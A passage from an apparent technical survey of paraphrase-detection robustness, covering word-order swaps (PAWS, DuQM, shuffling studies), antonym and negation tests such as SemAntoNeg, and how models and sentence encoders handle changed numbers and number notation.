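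| BERT | Both sentences processed together | 90.5% | 33.5% | 35.1% |

All six models score below 40% on a two-way choice, which is worse than random guessing. The reason is that models trained on QQP tend to label any pair with high overlap a paraphrase, as Zhang and colleagues report, and a program that always did so would score about 31%. A stricter threshold would raise the accuracy by rejecting more pairs, but the areas suggest that it would do little to separate paraphrases from the rest, since the models' scores rank the pairs not much better than chance. DIIN did no better on the Wikipedia part, where its area was 46.0% against a base rate of 44.2%.

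The models' ranking on QQP does not predict their ranking on PAWS. BERT leads on QQP but falls behind ESIM and the BiLSTM on PAWS. The order on PAWS is uncertain, though, because the Quora part has no separate test set. These scores come from its 677 development pairs, which is few enough to give each score a margin of error of three or four points.

BERT can represent word order, unlike a bag of words, but it scored only 33.5% when trained on QQP alone. Adding PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT to 85.0% and left the bag of words at 30.0%, so BERT's low score was evidently due to the shortage of counterexamples in QQP, not to its architecture.

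### Versions in seven other languages

English depends heavily on word order, so the failure might have been limited to English. For *PAWS-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had professional translators translate part of the Wikipedia test material into French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The translated set has 23,659 pairs, just under 4,000 per language, and about 45% are paraphrases. Each language also has a machine-translated training set. All the versions come from the same English pairs, so researchers can compare a model's accuracy across languages. After training on PAWS data in all seven languages, a multilingual BERT scored between 83.1% (Japanese) and 90.8% (French) on the translated pairs.

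The translators worked on each sentence separately, and each translated pair kept its English label. Both choices introduce noise. A name can be translated differently in the two sentences, as in a German pair with "Slovak" in one and "Slowake" in the other. Mistakes in PAWS also carry over. In one pair labelled as a paraphrase, Thomas Wright Hill marries Sarah Lea in one sentence, while in the other, Sarah marries "Lea Thomas Wright Hill". For 32 of the 2,000 test pairs, the multilingual model's prediction differed from the label in every language. Yang and colleagues found that most of these pairs were hard or ambiguous and some had wrong labels.

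*RuPAWS* (Martynov, Krotova and colleagues, 2022) is a Russian version of PAWS with 8,814 pairs, 39% of them paraphrases. The researchers used automatic filters to remove incoherent PAWS sentences, such as "I just turned 13 and I was I 5", and machine-translated the rest. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they had native speakers relabel the pairs and kept only those on which both raters agreed. Names remained a problem because a translation program may spell a foreign name in several ways. A name differed between the two sentences in 52% of the paraphrases that the best trained model wrongly rejected.

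Martynov and colleagues tested RuBERT, a Russian version of BERT, after training it only on pairs of news headlines. It scored 85.0% on other headline pairs and 39.1% on RuPAWS. Its F1 on RuPAWS was 56.2%, and the two figures together reveal what the model was doing. If T is the percentage of pairs it correctly called paraphrases, and 60.9% is its error rate, then

F1 = 2T / (2T + 60.9) = 0.562, so T ≈ 39.1

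T is as large as the accuracy, so every correct answer, allowing for rounding, was "paraphrase". RuBERT correctly rejected almost none of the non-paraphrases.

### Swaps that keep the meaning

DuQM, the Chinese test set, has 533 harmless swaps, which keep the meaning ("fish and eggs" becomes "eggs and fish"), and 497 harmful ones, which change it ("Beijing to Shanghai" becomes "Shanghai to Beijing"). To find them, Zhu and colleagues searched the search log for pairs of questions exactly four character edits apart, the number needed to exchange two two-character words. They then compared the questions' grammatical structures to see whether the exchanged words had symmetric roles.

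This table covers the six models trained on LCQMC. The last column is the share of harmless swaps that the model labels as paraphrases minus the share of harmful swaps that it labels as paraphrases.

| Model | Right on "fish and eggs" swaps | Right on "Beijing to Shanghai" swaps | Difference in "paraphrase" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 97.3% | 14.5% | 11.8 points |
| ERNIE-base | 98.0% | 18.3% | 16.3 points |
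| RoBERTa-base | 95.2% | 26.8% | 22.0 points |
| MacBERT-base | 95.9% | 26.4% | 22.3 points |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.3% | 52.0% | 45.3 points |
| MacBERT-large | 92.5% | 49.1% | 41.6 points |

BERT called 97.3% of the harmless swaps paraphrases, but it also called 85.5% of the harmful ones paraphrases, so it answered nearly the same way whether or not the swap changed the meaning. Neither accuracy score shows this alone. The 97.3% on harmless swaps would suggest that BERT knows very well when order doesn't matter, and the 14.5% on harmful swaps could come from a model that understands word order but has trouble with place names, or from one that ignores order. If a model couldn't tell harmless swaps from harmful ones at all, its two scores would add up to 100% (for example, 97% and 3%, or 60% and 40%), while BERT's add up to 111.8%.

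The larger models do better when both columns are considered together. RoBERTa-large scores four points lower than BERT on the harmless swaps but rejects more than three times as many of the harmful ones. It is still wrong on nearly half of the harmful swaps. The results for MacBERT-large varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points.

A model could score high on both sets by relying on the linking word, since swaps around "and" tend to be harmless and swaps around "to" or "than" tend to be harmful. DuQM has 49 pairs that bear on this, in which a swap and a reversal cancel out, such as "Are men taller than women?" and "Are women shorter than men?" RoBERTa-large, the best model on the harmful swaps, was right on only 23.1% of these pairs, while BERT was right on 47.6%. The percentages are rough with so few pairs, but they are consistent with a model that has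 learned to treat a swap around "than" as changing the meaning, without taking the whole question into account.

Accuracy on questions with an added passive marker can also be misleading. This is the only DuQM edit type with both labels, 94 paraphrases and 37 non-paraphrases, so answering "paraphrase" every time scores 71.8%. ERNIE-base scored 72.5%. RoBERTa-large, at 85.2%, was the only model to beat the constant answer by more than six points.

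### Random shuffling

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took question pairs that a model had labelled correctly, half of them duplicates, and randomly shuffled the words of the first question. One question about marijuana and lung cancer became "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" On QQP, the models kept 83.2% of their correct labels after the shuffling, averaged over BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller relative called ALBERT. On MRPC, they kept 83.9%.

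These figures need some care, because a non-duplicate is still a non-duplicate after shuffling. A model that rejected every shuffled question would keep half its labels. Pham and colleagues correct for this with a word-order sensitivity score:

s = (100 − p) / (100 − 50)

Here p is the percentage of labels that stay the same, so s is 1 for a model that falls to chance and 0 for one that is unaffected. QQP models score 0.34 and MRPC models 0.32. Models trained to judge whether a sentence is grammatical score 0.99, so networks of this kind can be highly sensitive to word order when the training task requires it. The QQP models kept 83.2% of their labels overall, so they must have kept at least 66% of the labels for duplicates, even if they kept every label for non-duplicates.

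Pham and colleagues also swapped just two randomly chosen nouns, which usually leaves a grammatical sentence with a different meaning. The models' labels stayed the same for 86.9% of QQP pairs and 96.5% of MRPC pairs. By the same arithmetic, the MRPC models still accepted at least 93% of the true paraphrases after the swap. Some of these acceptances may be reasonable, since MRPC's labels are loose and one misplaced noun can leave most of the content of a long news sentence intact.

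Part of the mechanism is visible in the attention heads of BERT-type models, the components that determine how much each word's representation draws on every other word. Pham and colleagues found that just three of the 144 heads in a base-size RoBERTa were responsible for most of the matching of similar words across the two sentences, regardless of position (76% on QQP and 83% on MRPC). They tested the importance of such heads on a related task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Switching off the 15 word-matching heads cut accuracy on previously correct examples to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads left it at 97.0%.

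Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, found much the same in entailment, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They shuffled both sentences of each pair 100 times. In their best-known result, RoBERTa-large labelled at least one shuffle correctly for 98.7% of pairs. This is weak evidence, because a program guessing among three labels would almost always be right at least once in 100 tries. There is stronger evidence in the pairs the model had labelled correctly in their normal order, where it also labelled 70.7% of the shuffles correctly. Two human experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs that RoBERTa had got right and scored 58.1% and 37.8%. Using only pairs that RoBERTa had got right favoured the model, but the experts clearly found the task hard.

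Models seem to need word order much less for QQP than for the Wikipedia part of PAWS. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained a RoBERTa with no information about word positions. After fine-tuning on QQP, it scored 87.8%, only 3.5 points below a normal RoBERTa. After fine-tuning on the Wikipedia part of PAWS, it scored 57.2%, compared with 94.5% for a normal RoBERTa. Always answering "not paraphrase" would score about the same as the model without position information.

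### Ignoring order and restoring it

A shuffled sentence often still has only one sensible reading, and a model might keep its answer because it has recovered that reading. The shuffling results therefore don't prove that these models treat a sentence as a bag of words. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, trained a network to put shuffled sentences back in order. It restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only one of the two can do the throwing, but 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John", where nothing but the order shows who won.

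They then measured how far the words of a real sentence determine their own order:

pmi = log₂( q(s | t) / p(s) )

Here q(s | t) is the probability that the reordering network assigns to the original sentence s given the shuffled words t, and p(s) is the probability that a language model assigns to s without t. A high value means that the words leave little doubt about their order. RoBERTa tended to keep its label more often when this value was high, although the 95% interval for the effect just includes zero (−0.09 to 3.67). The effect was nearly absent on MRPC. Some QQP questions were hard to restore. For example, the network turned a question about the effect on India if Donald Trump became president of the US into one about the effect on the US if he became president of India.

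The fluency filter in PAWS keeps a swap only if a language model assigns the new order nearly as high a probability as the old one, which excludes most sentences whose order can be inferred from their words. Shuffling, by contrast, mostly tests sentences in which order is redundant, so a model can pass by restoring the order or by ignoring it. In a meaningful swap, both sentences are already well formed, so there is no order to restore, and a model that ignores order cannot tell them apart.

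The distinction between ignoring word order and restoring it matters more for newer models, which are good at repairing damaged text. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters inside every word of recent news passages, and GPT-4 undid about 95% of the damage when asked to restore the originals. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) shuffled the words in the facts that language models needed to answer a question. This had minimal impact on their answers, but the paper acknowledges that the models may have restored the order internally. Resistance to shuffling is therefore poor evidence that such a model ignores word order.

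Such models are still sensitive to some changes in order. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that rearranging parts of an input, such as the answer choices in a multiple-choice question, almost always lowered accuracy, even for the strongest models tested. Reordering the choices does not change the correct answer, so this sensitivity is a fault. Language models can thus react too little when words move and too much when whole options do. A test can distinguish faults from skill only if the correct answer is known for each reordering.

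## Antonym and negation tests

Changing "low" to "high" in a question about fat in fruit reverses its meaning and leaves every other word in place. Adding "not" to a statement does the same. Making both changes roughly restores the meaning, since "not high in fat" is close to "low in fat". Researchers use these three edits to test whether a model detects a reversal and whether it treats two reversals as canceling out.

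### Why opposites get similar vectors

Most language models learn what words mean from the words around them, so words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. This works well for synonyms, but it also gives opposites similar vectors, because people write about high prices in much the same sentences as low ones. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić et al., 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of some words in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. The closest word to "east" was "west". The five closest to "expensive" included "pricey" and "costly", but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

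Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues (2013), in *Computing Lexical Contrast*, matched each of 1,358 pairs of opposites with a pair of synonyms that shared one of its words, such as "agitation" and "calmness" with "agitation" and "ferment". On average, the opposites occurred in more similar contexts than the synonyms did. Both groups varied widely, so the similarity of two words' contexts can't be used to tell whether they are opposites or synonyms. One reason is that opposites usually differ in a single respect. A giant and a dwarf both eat, walk and think, but differ mainly in height.

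A dictionary can supply the missing information. Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted existing word vectors to reduce a cost with three parts. The part for antonyms simplifies to

cost = Σ max(0, cos(u, w))

where the sum runs over all pairs of antonyms u and w in the dictionary. The cost falls until each pair's vectors are at right angles. The other two parts pull synonyms together and keep the remaining words near their old neighbours. The adjustment raised the correlation between GloVe's similarities and human ratings from 0.41 to 0.58. Using only antonyms from WordNet gave 0.52, while using only synonyms gave 0.46, so the vectors had been missing information about opposites in particular.

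Newer models encode whether words are synonyms or antonyms, but cosine similarity hardly reflects this. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found that in Llama 3.1 the average cosine between two synonyms was almost the same as between a synonym and an antonym. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to sort word pairs into five groups: synonyms, antonyms, broader terms, narrower terms and unrelated words. At the best layer, it correctly classified 98% of antonyms and 74% of synonyms. A sentence encoder that compares vectors by cosine can therefore miss an opposition that the vectors encode, but a pair classifier can learn to use it.

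### Single-word swaps in entailment

The single-word swap test comes from research on entailment. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took sentences from the training data of a large entailment dataset and replaced one word in each. Some replacements were synonyms or more general words, and others were antonyms or incompatible words, such as "electric guitar" for "saxophone". All the replacement words appeared in the models' training data.

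Three models whose only information about words came from word vectors scored between 84.7% and 87.9% on the ordinary test and between 51.9% and 65.6% on the new pairs. The overall score on the new pairs is hard to interpret, because 87% of them are contradictions and a program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten all three models. The scores by type of word are more useful. The models were right on 86% to 99.7% of synonyms but only 42% to 70% of one group of antonyms, as we would expect if they treated words with similar vectors as equivalent. In one model, whose word vectors were fixed during training, accuracy on contradictions fell from 46.2% for word pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.6 to 20.2% for pairs above 0.9.

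Another model, which could adjust its vectors, learned many oppositions pair by pair. It was right on 40.2% of contradictions when the two words had never appeared together in a training contradiction, and on 98.5% when they had appeared together at least 100 times. A high score on common antonyms can therefore come from memorising those pairs.

### What each edit exposes

The table applies the three edits to "That is good." Overlap is Jaccard similarity with that sentence.

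| Second sentence | Edit | Overlap | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That is not good. | negation | 0.75 | no |
| That is bad. | antonym | 0.50 | no |
| That is not bad. | both | 0.40 | roughly |

The paraphrase has the lowest overlap, so a model that relies on shared words cannot accept it without also accepting both reversals. This holds for longer sentences too. If the original has n different words and no "not", the overlap is n/(n + 1) for the negation, (n − 1)/(n + 1) for the antonym and (n − 1)/(n + 2) for the paraphrase, which makes both changes.

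The single edits, which either swap in an antonym or add "not", expose a reliance on word overlap. But a model can pass them by treating any antonym or unmatched "not" as a sign of different meanings. Only the double edit, which makes both changes, exposes this shortcut, because the model also rejects the paraphrase "That is not bad". CheckList's negation tests exposed the same shortcut in RoBERTa.

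### Where "not high" is not "low"

The double edit fully restores the meaning for only some opposites. Mohammad and colleagues distinguish pairs such as "open" and "shut", which cover all the possibilities, from pairs such as "hot" and "cold", which leave a middle ground. A door that is not open is shut, but a drink that is not hot may be at room temperature.

"High" and "low" also leave a middle ground. Fruit that is low in fat is not high in fat, but fruit that is not high in fat may have a moderate amount. "Low" therefore entails "not high" but not the reverse, so the two are paraphrases only under the loose definition. People often disagree about whether a pair of opposites has a middle ground. When Mohammad and colleagues asked about eight annotators per pair, on average only about 70% gave the majority answer for adjectives. A model that rejects "not high" as a paraphrase of "low" may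 thus be applying a stricter definition than the people who labelled the pair.

### Opposition or a rule?

DuQM has 305 question pairs with an antonym, 292 with an added negation and 59 with both. It labels all the pairs with only one of these edits as non-paraphrases and all the pairs with both as paraphrases. Zhu and colleagues report accuracies on the antonym pairs from 50.6% for BERT-base to 91.7% for RoBERTa-large. Accuracies on the pairs with both edits were lower, from 29.9% for BERT-base to 53.6% for MacBERT-large.

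The table shows the share of pairs that each model called paraphrases, converted from accuracies. It also includes 453 pairs in which a synonym replaces an adjective. An ideal model would have 100% in the first and last columns and 0% in the middle two.

| Model | Synonym (same) | Antonym (different) | Negation (different) | Negation and antonym (same) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 75.7% | 49.4% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
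| ERNIE-base | 77.3% | 30.4% | 13.3% | 34.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 78.8% | 35.0% | 16.2% | 39.0% |
| MacBERT-base | 74.8% | 26.9% | 9.2% | 31.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.4% | 8.3% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| MacBERT-large | 88.5% | 9.3% | 9.6% | 53.6% |

The large models clearly distinguish antonyms from synonyms. RoBERTa-large accepted 79.4% of the synonym swaps and 8.3% of the antonym swaps, so it was not rejecting every pair with a changed adjective. The gap was much smaller for BERT.

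It is less clear whether the large models understand opposition or have only learned that an antonym signals a different meaning. If they applied only that rule and a similar one for negation, they should accept double edits no more often than single ones, because a double edit triggers both rules. But both large models accepted double edits more than three times as often as either kind of single edit, which suggests that they can sometimes detect that the two changes cancel.

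But they often fail to. RoBERTa-large rejected 59% of the double edits, and it also rejected most of the "taller" and "shorter" questions in which a word swap and an antonym cancel out. A reasonable guess is that the large models treat opposites as strong evidence of a difference and override that evidence for some phrases.

The evidence is thin because there are only 59 double edits and they come from different questions than the single edits. In Zhu and colleagues' example, one question is about being "too excited" and the other is about someone who "can't calm down". A model might accept the pair as a paraphrase because the two phrases are used in similar ways, without processing the negation. Rejecting the pair could also be reasonable, since a person who can't calm down may be angry rather than excited.

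### SemAntoNeg

A cleaner test makes all three edits to the same sentence. Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022) built one for sentence encoders, called SemAntoNeg, in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*. Each input, such as "I'm guilty", comes with three options: "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent". The encoder's choice is the option whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the input's. The test needs no decision threshold, and random guessing gives 33.3% accuracy.

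This format also reduces the problem of the middle ground. An encoder only has to place "That is good" closer to "That is not bad" than to either of the two reversals, so it does not have to treat the first two sentences as equivalent.

Vahtola and colleagues started with 1.5 million English sentence pairs from a collection of subtitle paraphrases. They kept the roughly 7,500 pairs in which exactly one sentence contained a negation. Some of these pairs contained no antonyms, such as "Are you cold?" and "Aren't you cold?", where the negation barely changes the question. The researchers therefore narrowed the set to 1,317 sentences containing both "not" and an adjective.

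For each sentence, a program made one version without "not", one with an antonym from WordNet, and one with both changes. The researchers then corrected grammatical errors such as "a evil idea" and removed false opposites such as "hungry" and "thirsty". This left 788 groups of four sentences. Each sentence serves once as the input, with the other three as options, so there are 3,152 items.

They tested 114 publicly available encoders. The table groups some of them by fine-tuning task and lists three encoders based on Google's T5 model separately.

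| Type of encoder | Number | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 15 | 66.6% | 83.7% | 93.6% |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 9 | 58.7% | 77.3% | 83.3% |
| Paraphrase | 15 | 0.0% | 58.7% | 79.9% |
| A broad mix of tasks | 8 | 1.9% | 14.1% | 35.4% |
| Based on T5 | 3 | 67.2% | 78.4% | 81.2% |

Surprisingly, encoders trained on paraphrases did worse than those trained on entailment. Vahtola and colleagues suggest that encoders mostly learn synonyms from paraphrase data, while entailment data contains more negation. Entailment training also includes contradictions, so it directly penalises an encoder for placing a sentence near its opposite. The advantage does not extend to paraphrase detection in general. A BERT-large encoder trained on entailment scored 87.4% on SemAntoNeg but 75.9% on MRPC, where the best paraphrase models exceed 90%.

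The most downloaded encoder in the collection, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, scored 1.9%, far below chance, because of the overlap pattern described above. The option that only adds or removes "not" always shares the most words with the input, and the correct option shares the fewest, so choosing by overlap scores 0%. Vahtola and colleagues found that the four paraphrase encoders that scored below chance mostly chose the option with only the negation changed.

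Because of this pattern, a program that always chose the option with the least overlap would get every item right without understanding anything. Encoders trained on other data are unlikely to follow such a rule, but one trained on SemAntoNeg could easily learn it. Vahtola and colleagues therefore recommend using the set only for testing. They also note that it covers only adjectives with "not", and that "good" appears in more than 270 of the inputs.

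Flaws in the test cause some of the remaining errors. The twelve best encoders all failed the same 105 items, and 70 of these treat "possible" and "actual" as opposites. The labels count "No, that's actual" as a paraphrase of "No, that's not possible", but anything actual must be possible, so the two sentences contradict each other. Another 17 items treat "the same" and "the other" as opposites, which is also doubtful. On these items, an encoder that failed may have represented the meaning better than one that passed.

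### Newer encoders

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, repeated the test with eight newer general-purpose encoders. They averaged 58.6%, compared with 33.3% (chance level) for two older ones. Three encoders built on large language models scored 55.0%, 58.5% and 81.8%. Even the best of these scored below a RoBERTa encoder trained on entailment, which scored 93.6% in the 2022 test. The training task seems to matter at least as much as the model's age or size.

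Cao also ran a simpler test of whether the encoders placed an input closer to a real paraphrase than to a negated copy of the input. For "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", most of the encoders placed the negated copy closer than the paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Over the whole test, the eight newer encoders placed the paraphrase closer 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

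Antonyms cause similar problems. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) measured the angle between the vectors of an original sentence and an edited one, with larger angles meaning less similarity. For the encoder SBERT, the average angle was 18° after a synonym swap, 27° after an antonym swap and 38° after an added negation. That order is sensible, but full paraphrases averaged 43°, so rewording a sentence changed its vector more than reversing its meaning did.

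In both of these comparisons, the paraphrases probably share fewer words with the original than the reversals do, so the comparisons mix the effects of meaning and wording. Frias (2026) held word overlap equal in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, and the best encoders did separate reversals from paraphrases.

Cao's attempt at a remedy also suggests that the vectors contain usable information about negation. He left the encoders unchanged and gave more weight to the dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations. The weight of dimension k is

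w_k = e^(a·v_k) / Σ_i e^(a·v_i)

Here v_k is the average amount that dimension k adds to the cosine with the paraphrase minus the cosine with the negation, and a sets how strongly to favour the useful dimensions. Weights learned from simple negations raised the newer encoders' average on SemAntoNeg only from 58.6% to 61.0%, while weights learned from 200 SemAntoNeg items raised it from 59.2% to 73.7% on the held-out items. Part of the larger gain may come from related sentences appearing in both training and test items, since each group of four sentences supplies four items. The small gain from simple negations suggests that separating a sentence from its negation is largely a different skill from recognising that a negation and an antonym cancel out.

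## Number tests

Edits to numbers can test a paraphrase model in two ways. Changing a value, such as "130" to "120", makes two sentences stop being paraphrases. They remain paraphrases if only the notation changes, such as "1" to "one" or "20 km" to "20 kilometers". The table applies both kinds of edit to the question "Is 7 hours of sleep enough?"

| Second question | Edit | Overlap | Same meaning? |
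|---|---|---|---|
| Is 5 hours of sleep enough? | value | 0.71 | no |
| Is seven hours of sleep enough? | notation | 0.71 | yes |
| Is five hours of sleep enough? | both | 0.71 | no |

Each question shares five of seven distinct words with the original, so word overlap cannot separate them. A model that ignores numbers accepts all three and passes the notation test. A model that rejects any pair whose numbers are written differently passes the value test but also rejects "seven hours". A model could pass the first two rows by accepting any digit paired with a number word and rejecting any pair of different digits, but it would then wrongly accept "five hours".

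### How a number reaches the model

Before a language model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The model starts with one learned vector for each token. "7" and "seven" are different tokens with no characters in common, so the model can learn that they are equal only from its training text. Writers often spell out small numbers in prose but use digits in tables, scores and addresses, so the two tokens also tend to appear in different contexts. *Disambiguating Numeral Sequences to Decipher Ancient Accounting Corpora* (2025) describes a 2019 finding that word vectors capture neither the size of numbers nor the equivalence of "3" and "three".

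Like "high" and "low", "130" and "120" are close because people use them in much the same sentences. They can also share most of their tokens. *MoMaTune* (2026), a study of language models applied to numerical records, changed single digits in 200 records. Every edit it kept changed exactly one token under the tokeniser of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of language models. Frias therefore groups quantity changes with negation, as edits that insert or swap one token and leave the rest unchanged.

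Changing a number's notation can alter its tokens more than changing its value does. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "1,100", which a tokeniser may split into "1", a comma and "100". Changing it to "1,200" would then replace one token. Deleting the comma would keep the value the same but remove a token, and might regroup the digits.

Shared digits also affect how models compare numbers. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked six language models how similar pairs of numbers were. Their answers reflected both the distance between the values and the resemblance between the digit strings. These can conflict, because 99 and 100 differ by only one but share no digits, while 100 and 900 share two of three.

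### Editing numbers without spoiling the labels

SwapNum, TextFlint's number edit for paraphrase data, finds the first all-digit word in the second sentence of a pair and replaces it. It then pairs the edited sentence with its unedited version and labels the pair "not paraphrase". It skips numbers from 1000 to 2020 because they may be years, so it leaves "1500 metres" unchanged but treats "2024" as an ordinary quantity. It also misses "3.5" and "two", although its documentation illustrates the edit with a sentence about "two hands".

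Stricter rules avoid some bad edits but also exclude good ones. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a program to edit mathematics questions. The program skips likely years, ordinals such as "3rd", fractions such as "1/2" and numbers inside words, then changes exactly one of the remaining numbers by a small amount. But a rule against changing numbers next to a slash would exclude DuQM's own example, which changes 130 to 120 in a question about whether a blood pressure of 130/100 is high.

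Notation changes need even more care. Converting digits to words turns "3rd" into "threerd" and "May 4" into "May four". *NumPert* (2025), a test for fact-checking models, converts counts, percentages and sums of money into words but leaves out ordinals, times and dates, except for durations such as "24 hours". Numbers used as names are also a problem. "Call 911" does not mean "call nine hundred and eleven", and changing "iPhone 6" to "iPhone 7" changes the product, not an amount. DuQM puts its iPhone example under product names, separate from its number edits.

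Rounding creates borderline paraphrases. Twenty kilometres is about 12.43 miles, so "12 miles" preserves the meaning only loosely. *NumPert* counts a true claim as still true when its number is replaced with an approximation or range that agrees with the evidence. This works for fact-checking, since "between 20 and 30 percent" is true if the figure is 25 percent. But the range does not entail the exact figure, so the two are not strict paraphrases. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) avoids the problem by allowing only exact conversions, such as 0.5 to 1/2 or 2 metres to 200 centimetres, which rules out replacing 1/3 with 0.33.

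The words around a number also affect meaning. "More than half of voters" and "half of voters" contain the same number but make different claims, so a program that only swaps numbers never produces such a pair. With comparison words, changing the number can also leave entailment in one direction, as "more than 20" entails "more than 10" but not the reverse. These two phrases are not strict paraphrases, but they don't contradict each other, so "not paraphrase" is a safer label for a changed number than "contradiction".

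### Changed values in question pairs

Zhu and colleagues report accuracies from 83.2% for BERT-base to 91.9% for MacBERT-large on DuQM's 1,116 pairs with a changed number. Larger models were not consistently more accurate, since ERNIE-base scored 91.4% and RoBERTa-large 88.1%. BERT scored only 50.6% on antonyms, so a changed number seems to be a stronger sign of difference for this model than a reversed adjective.

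Like most edit types in DuQM, however, this one contains only non-paraphrases, so a program that rejects any pair whose numbers don't match would score 100%. The figures therefore don't show whether models recognize the same number in different notations. The same models might reject pairs with "7" in one sentence and "seven" in the other just as often.

In a much smaller group of 22 pairs, the numeral stays the same but the measure word changes, so the price of a bunch of flowers becomes the price of a single flower. The six models scored between 25.7% and 34.9%, mostly accepting these pairs as paraphrases. This gives some reason to think that the models react to the numeral rather than the amount, but 22 pairs are too few to settle the question, and the models may just know little about measure words.

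English results are much worse. *DABERT* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) used TextFlint to replace numbers in QQP and tested BERT and several modified versions of it.

| Model | What it adds to BERT | Ordinary QQP | Changed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | nothing | 89.0% | 57.0% |
| SyntaxBERT | grammatical structure | 89.6% | 56.4% |
| UERBERT | knowledge of synonyms | 90.5% | 54.9% |
| SemBERT | information about meaning | 90.2% | 53.2% |
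| DABERT | explicit comparison of differences | 91.3% | 62.8% |

ALBERT scored 55.2% on the changed numbers. Wang and colleagues call the edit NumWord, TextFlint's name for its entailment version, but both versions change the number with the same function and give every pair the same label. If none of the QQP pairs are paraphrases, BERT accepted 43% of them as duplicates. In one pair it got wrong, one question asks how many 12-digit numbers have digits that sum to 4, and the other asks the same about 42-digit numbers.

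The three models that add grammar, synonyms or semantic information to BERT were more accurate than plain BERT on ordinary QQP, but slightly less accurate on pairs with changed numbers. DABERT did better on these pairs, though it still failed on 37% of them. Ordinary attention measures how well words match. DABERT adds a second kind that subtracts one word's representation from another's, which makes small differences more prominent.

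It is unclear why models did so much better on DuQM than on the edited QQP pairs. The reason may be QQP's shortage of counterexamples, but the two tests also differ in language, in the models and in how the questions were chosen, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

The same edit also greatly reduces accuracy on entailment. Gui and colleagues tested eight models on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many kinds of text, and average accuracy fell from 86.0% to 50.6%. The largest version of ALBERT had the highest score before the edit (89.0%) and the lowest after it (46.8%). Some of the drop may come from wrong labels, since TextFlint marks every edited pair as a contradiction. For example, "she has three sisters" does not contradict "she has two sisters", at least on a literal reading, because someone with three sisters also has two.

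### Numbers in sentence vectors

Sentence encoders must represent a number in the same vector as the rest of the sentence. To test how well that vector preserves the number, Deng and colleagues built EmbedNum-1K, a set of 1,000 finance questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", Alice has a 20% stake in one answer and a 5% stake in the other. An encoder is right if the question's cosine similarity is higher with the correct answer than with the incorrect one.

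Thirteen encoders averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Those built on large language models averaged 56%, and the smaller, BERT-like ones 51%. Accuracy depended heavily on the format of the numbers. NV-Embed-v2 scored 74.2% on numbers such as 0.8 but 49.7% on four-digit numbers with a comma. The encoders also did markedly better on questions about values above a limit than on those about values below one. An encoder that always favoured the larger number would score 50% overall, because the questions are split evenly between the two kinds.

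This is harder than noticing that two numbers differ, since the encoder has to place "over 15%" nearer to 20% than to 5%. Deng and colleagues made a simpler measurement that bears more directly on paraphrase. They wrote 1,000 copies of a sentence about a shareholder, varying only the size of the holding, from 1 to 1,000, and compared each copy with the next. With the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the cosine similarities were close to 1, and higher than when the encoder received the numbers alone. The shared wording largely determines the vector, so a threshold low enough to accept real paraphrases would probably accept these pairs too.

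The number may still be in the vector, even if cosine similarity hardly reflects it. Deng and colleagues trained a linear model to predict each answer's number from its vector, and concluded that numbers were easier to recover from the smaller encoders. Their scores point the other way. They used adjusted R²:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

Here R² measures how well the predictions fit (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average), n is the number of test examples and p is the length of the vector. There were apparently 300 test examples, and the vectors had between 384 and 4,096 dimensions. This makes the denominator negative, which explains why all the reported scores exceed 1, and a higher score means a worse fit. Reversing the adjustment gives an R² between about 0.8 and 0.94 for five of the encoders built on language models, and below zero for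 two of the smaller ones. If this reading is right, the large encoders retain numbers, much as language models retain the difference between synonyms and antonyms without showing it in the cosine.

### The same value in another notation

Few tests directly examine how paraphrase models handle numbers rewritten as words. DuQM has no such pairs, and SwapNum generates none. SwapNum's code contains a line for producing an entailed sentence, but the developers disabled it. The TextAttack toolkit's *Word Swap by Changing Number* loads converters between digits and number words but uses them to alter numbers. The best evidence on notation therefore comes from other tasks.

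Deng and colleagues repeated their retrieval test with numbers written out, as in "twenty-four" for "24". Most encoders did slightly better with words, perhaps because tokenisers keep common words whole. But accuracy stayed low, so splitting digits cannot be the main problem. Each run used only one number format, so the test does not show whether an encoder places "24" near "twenty-four".

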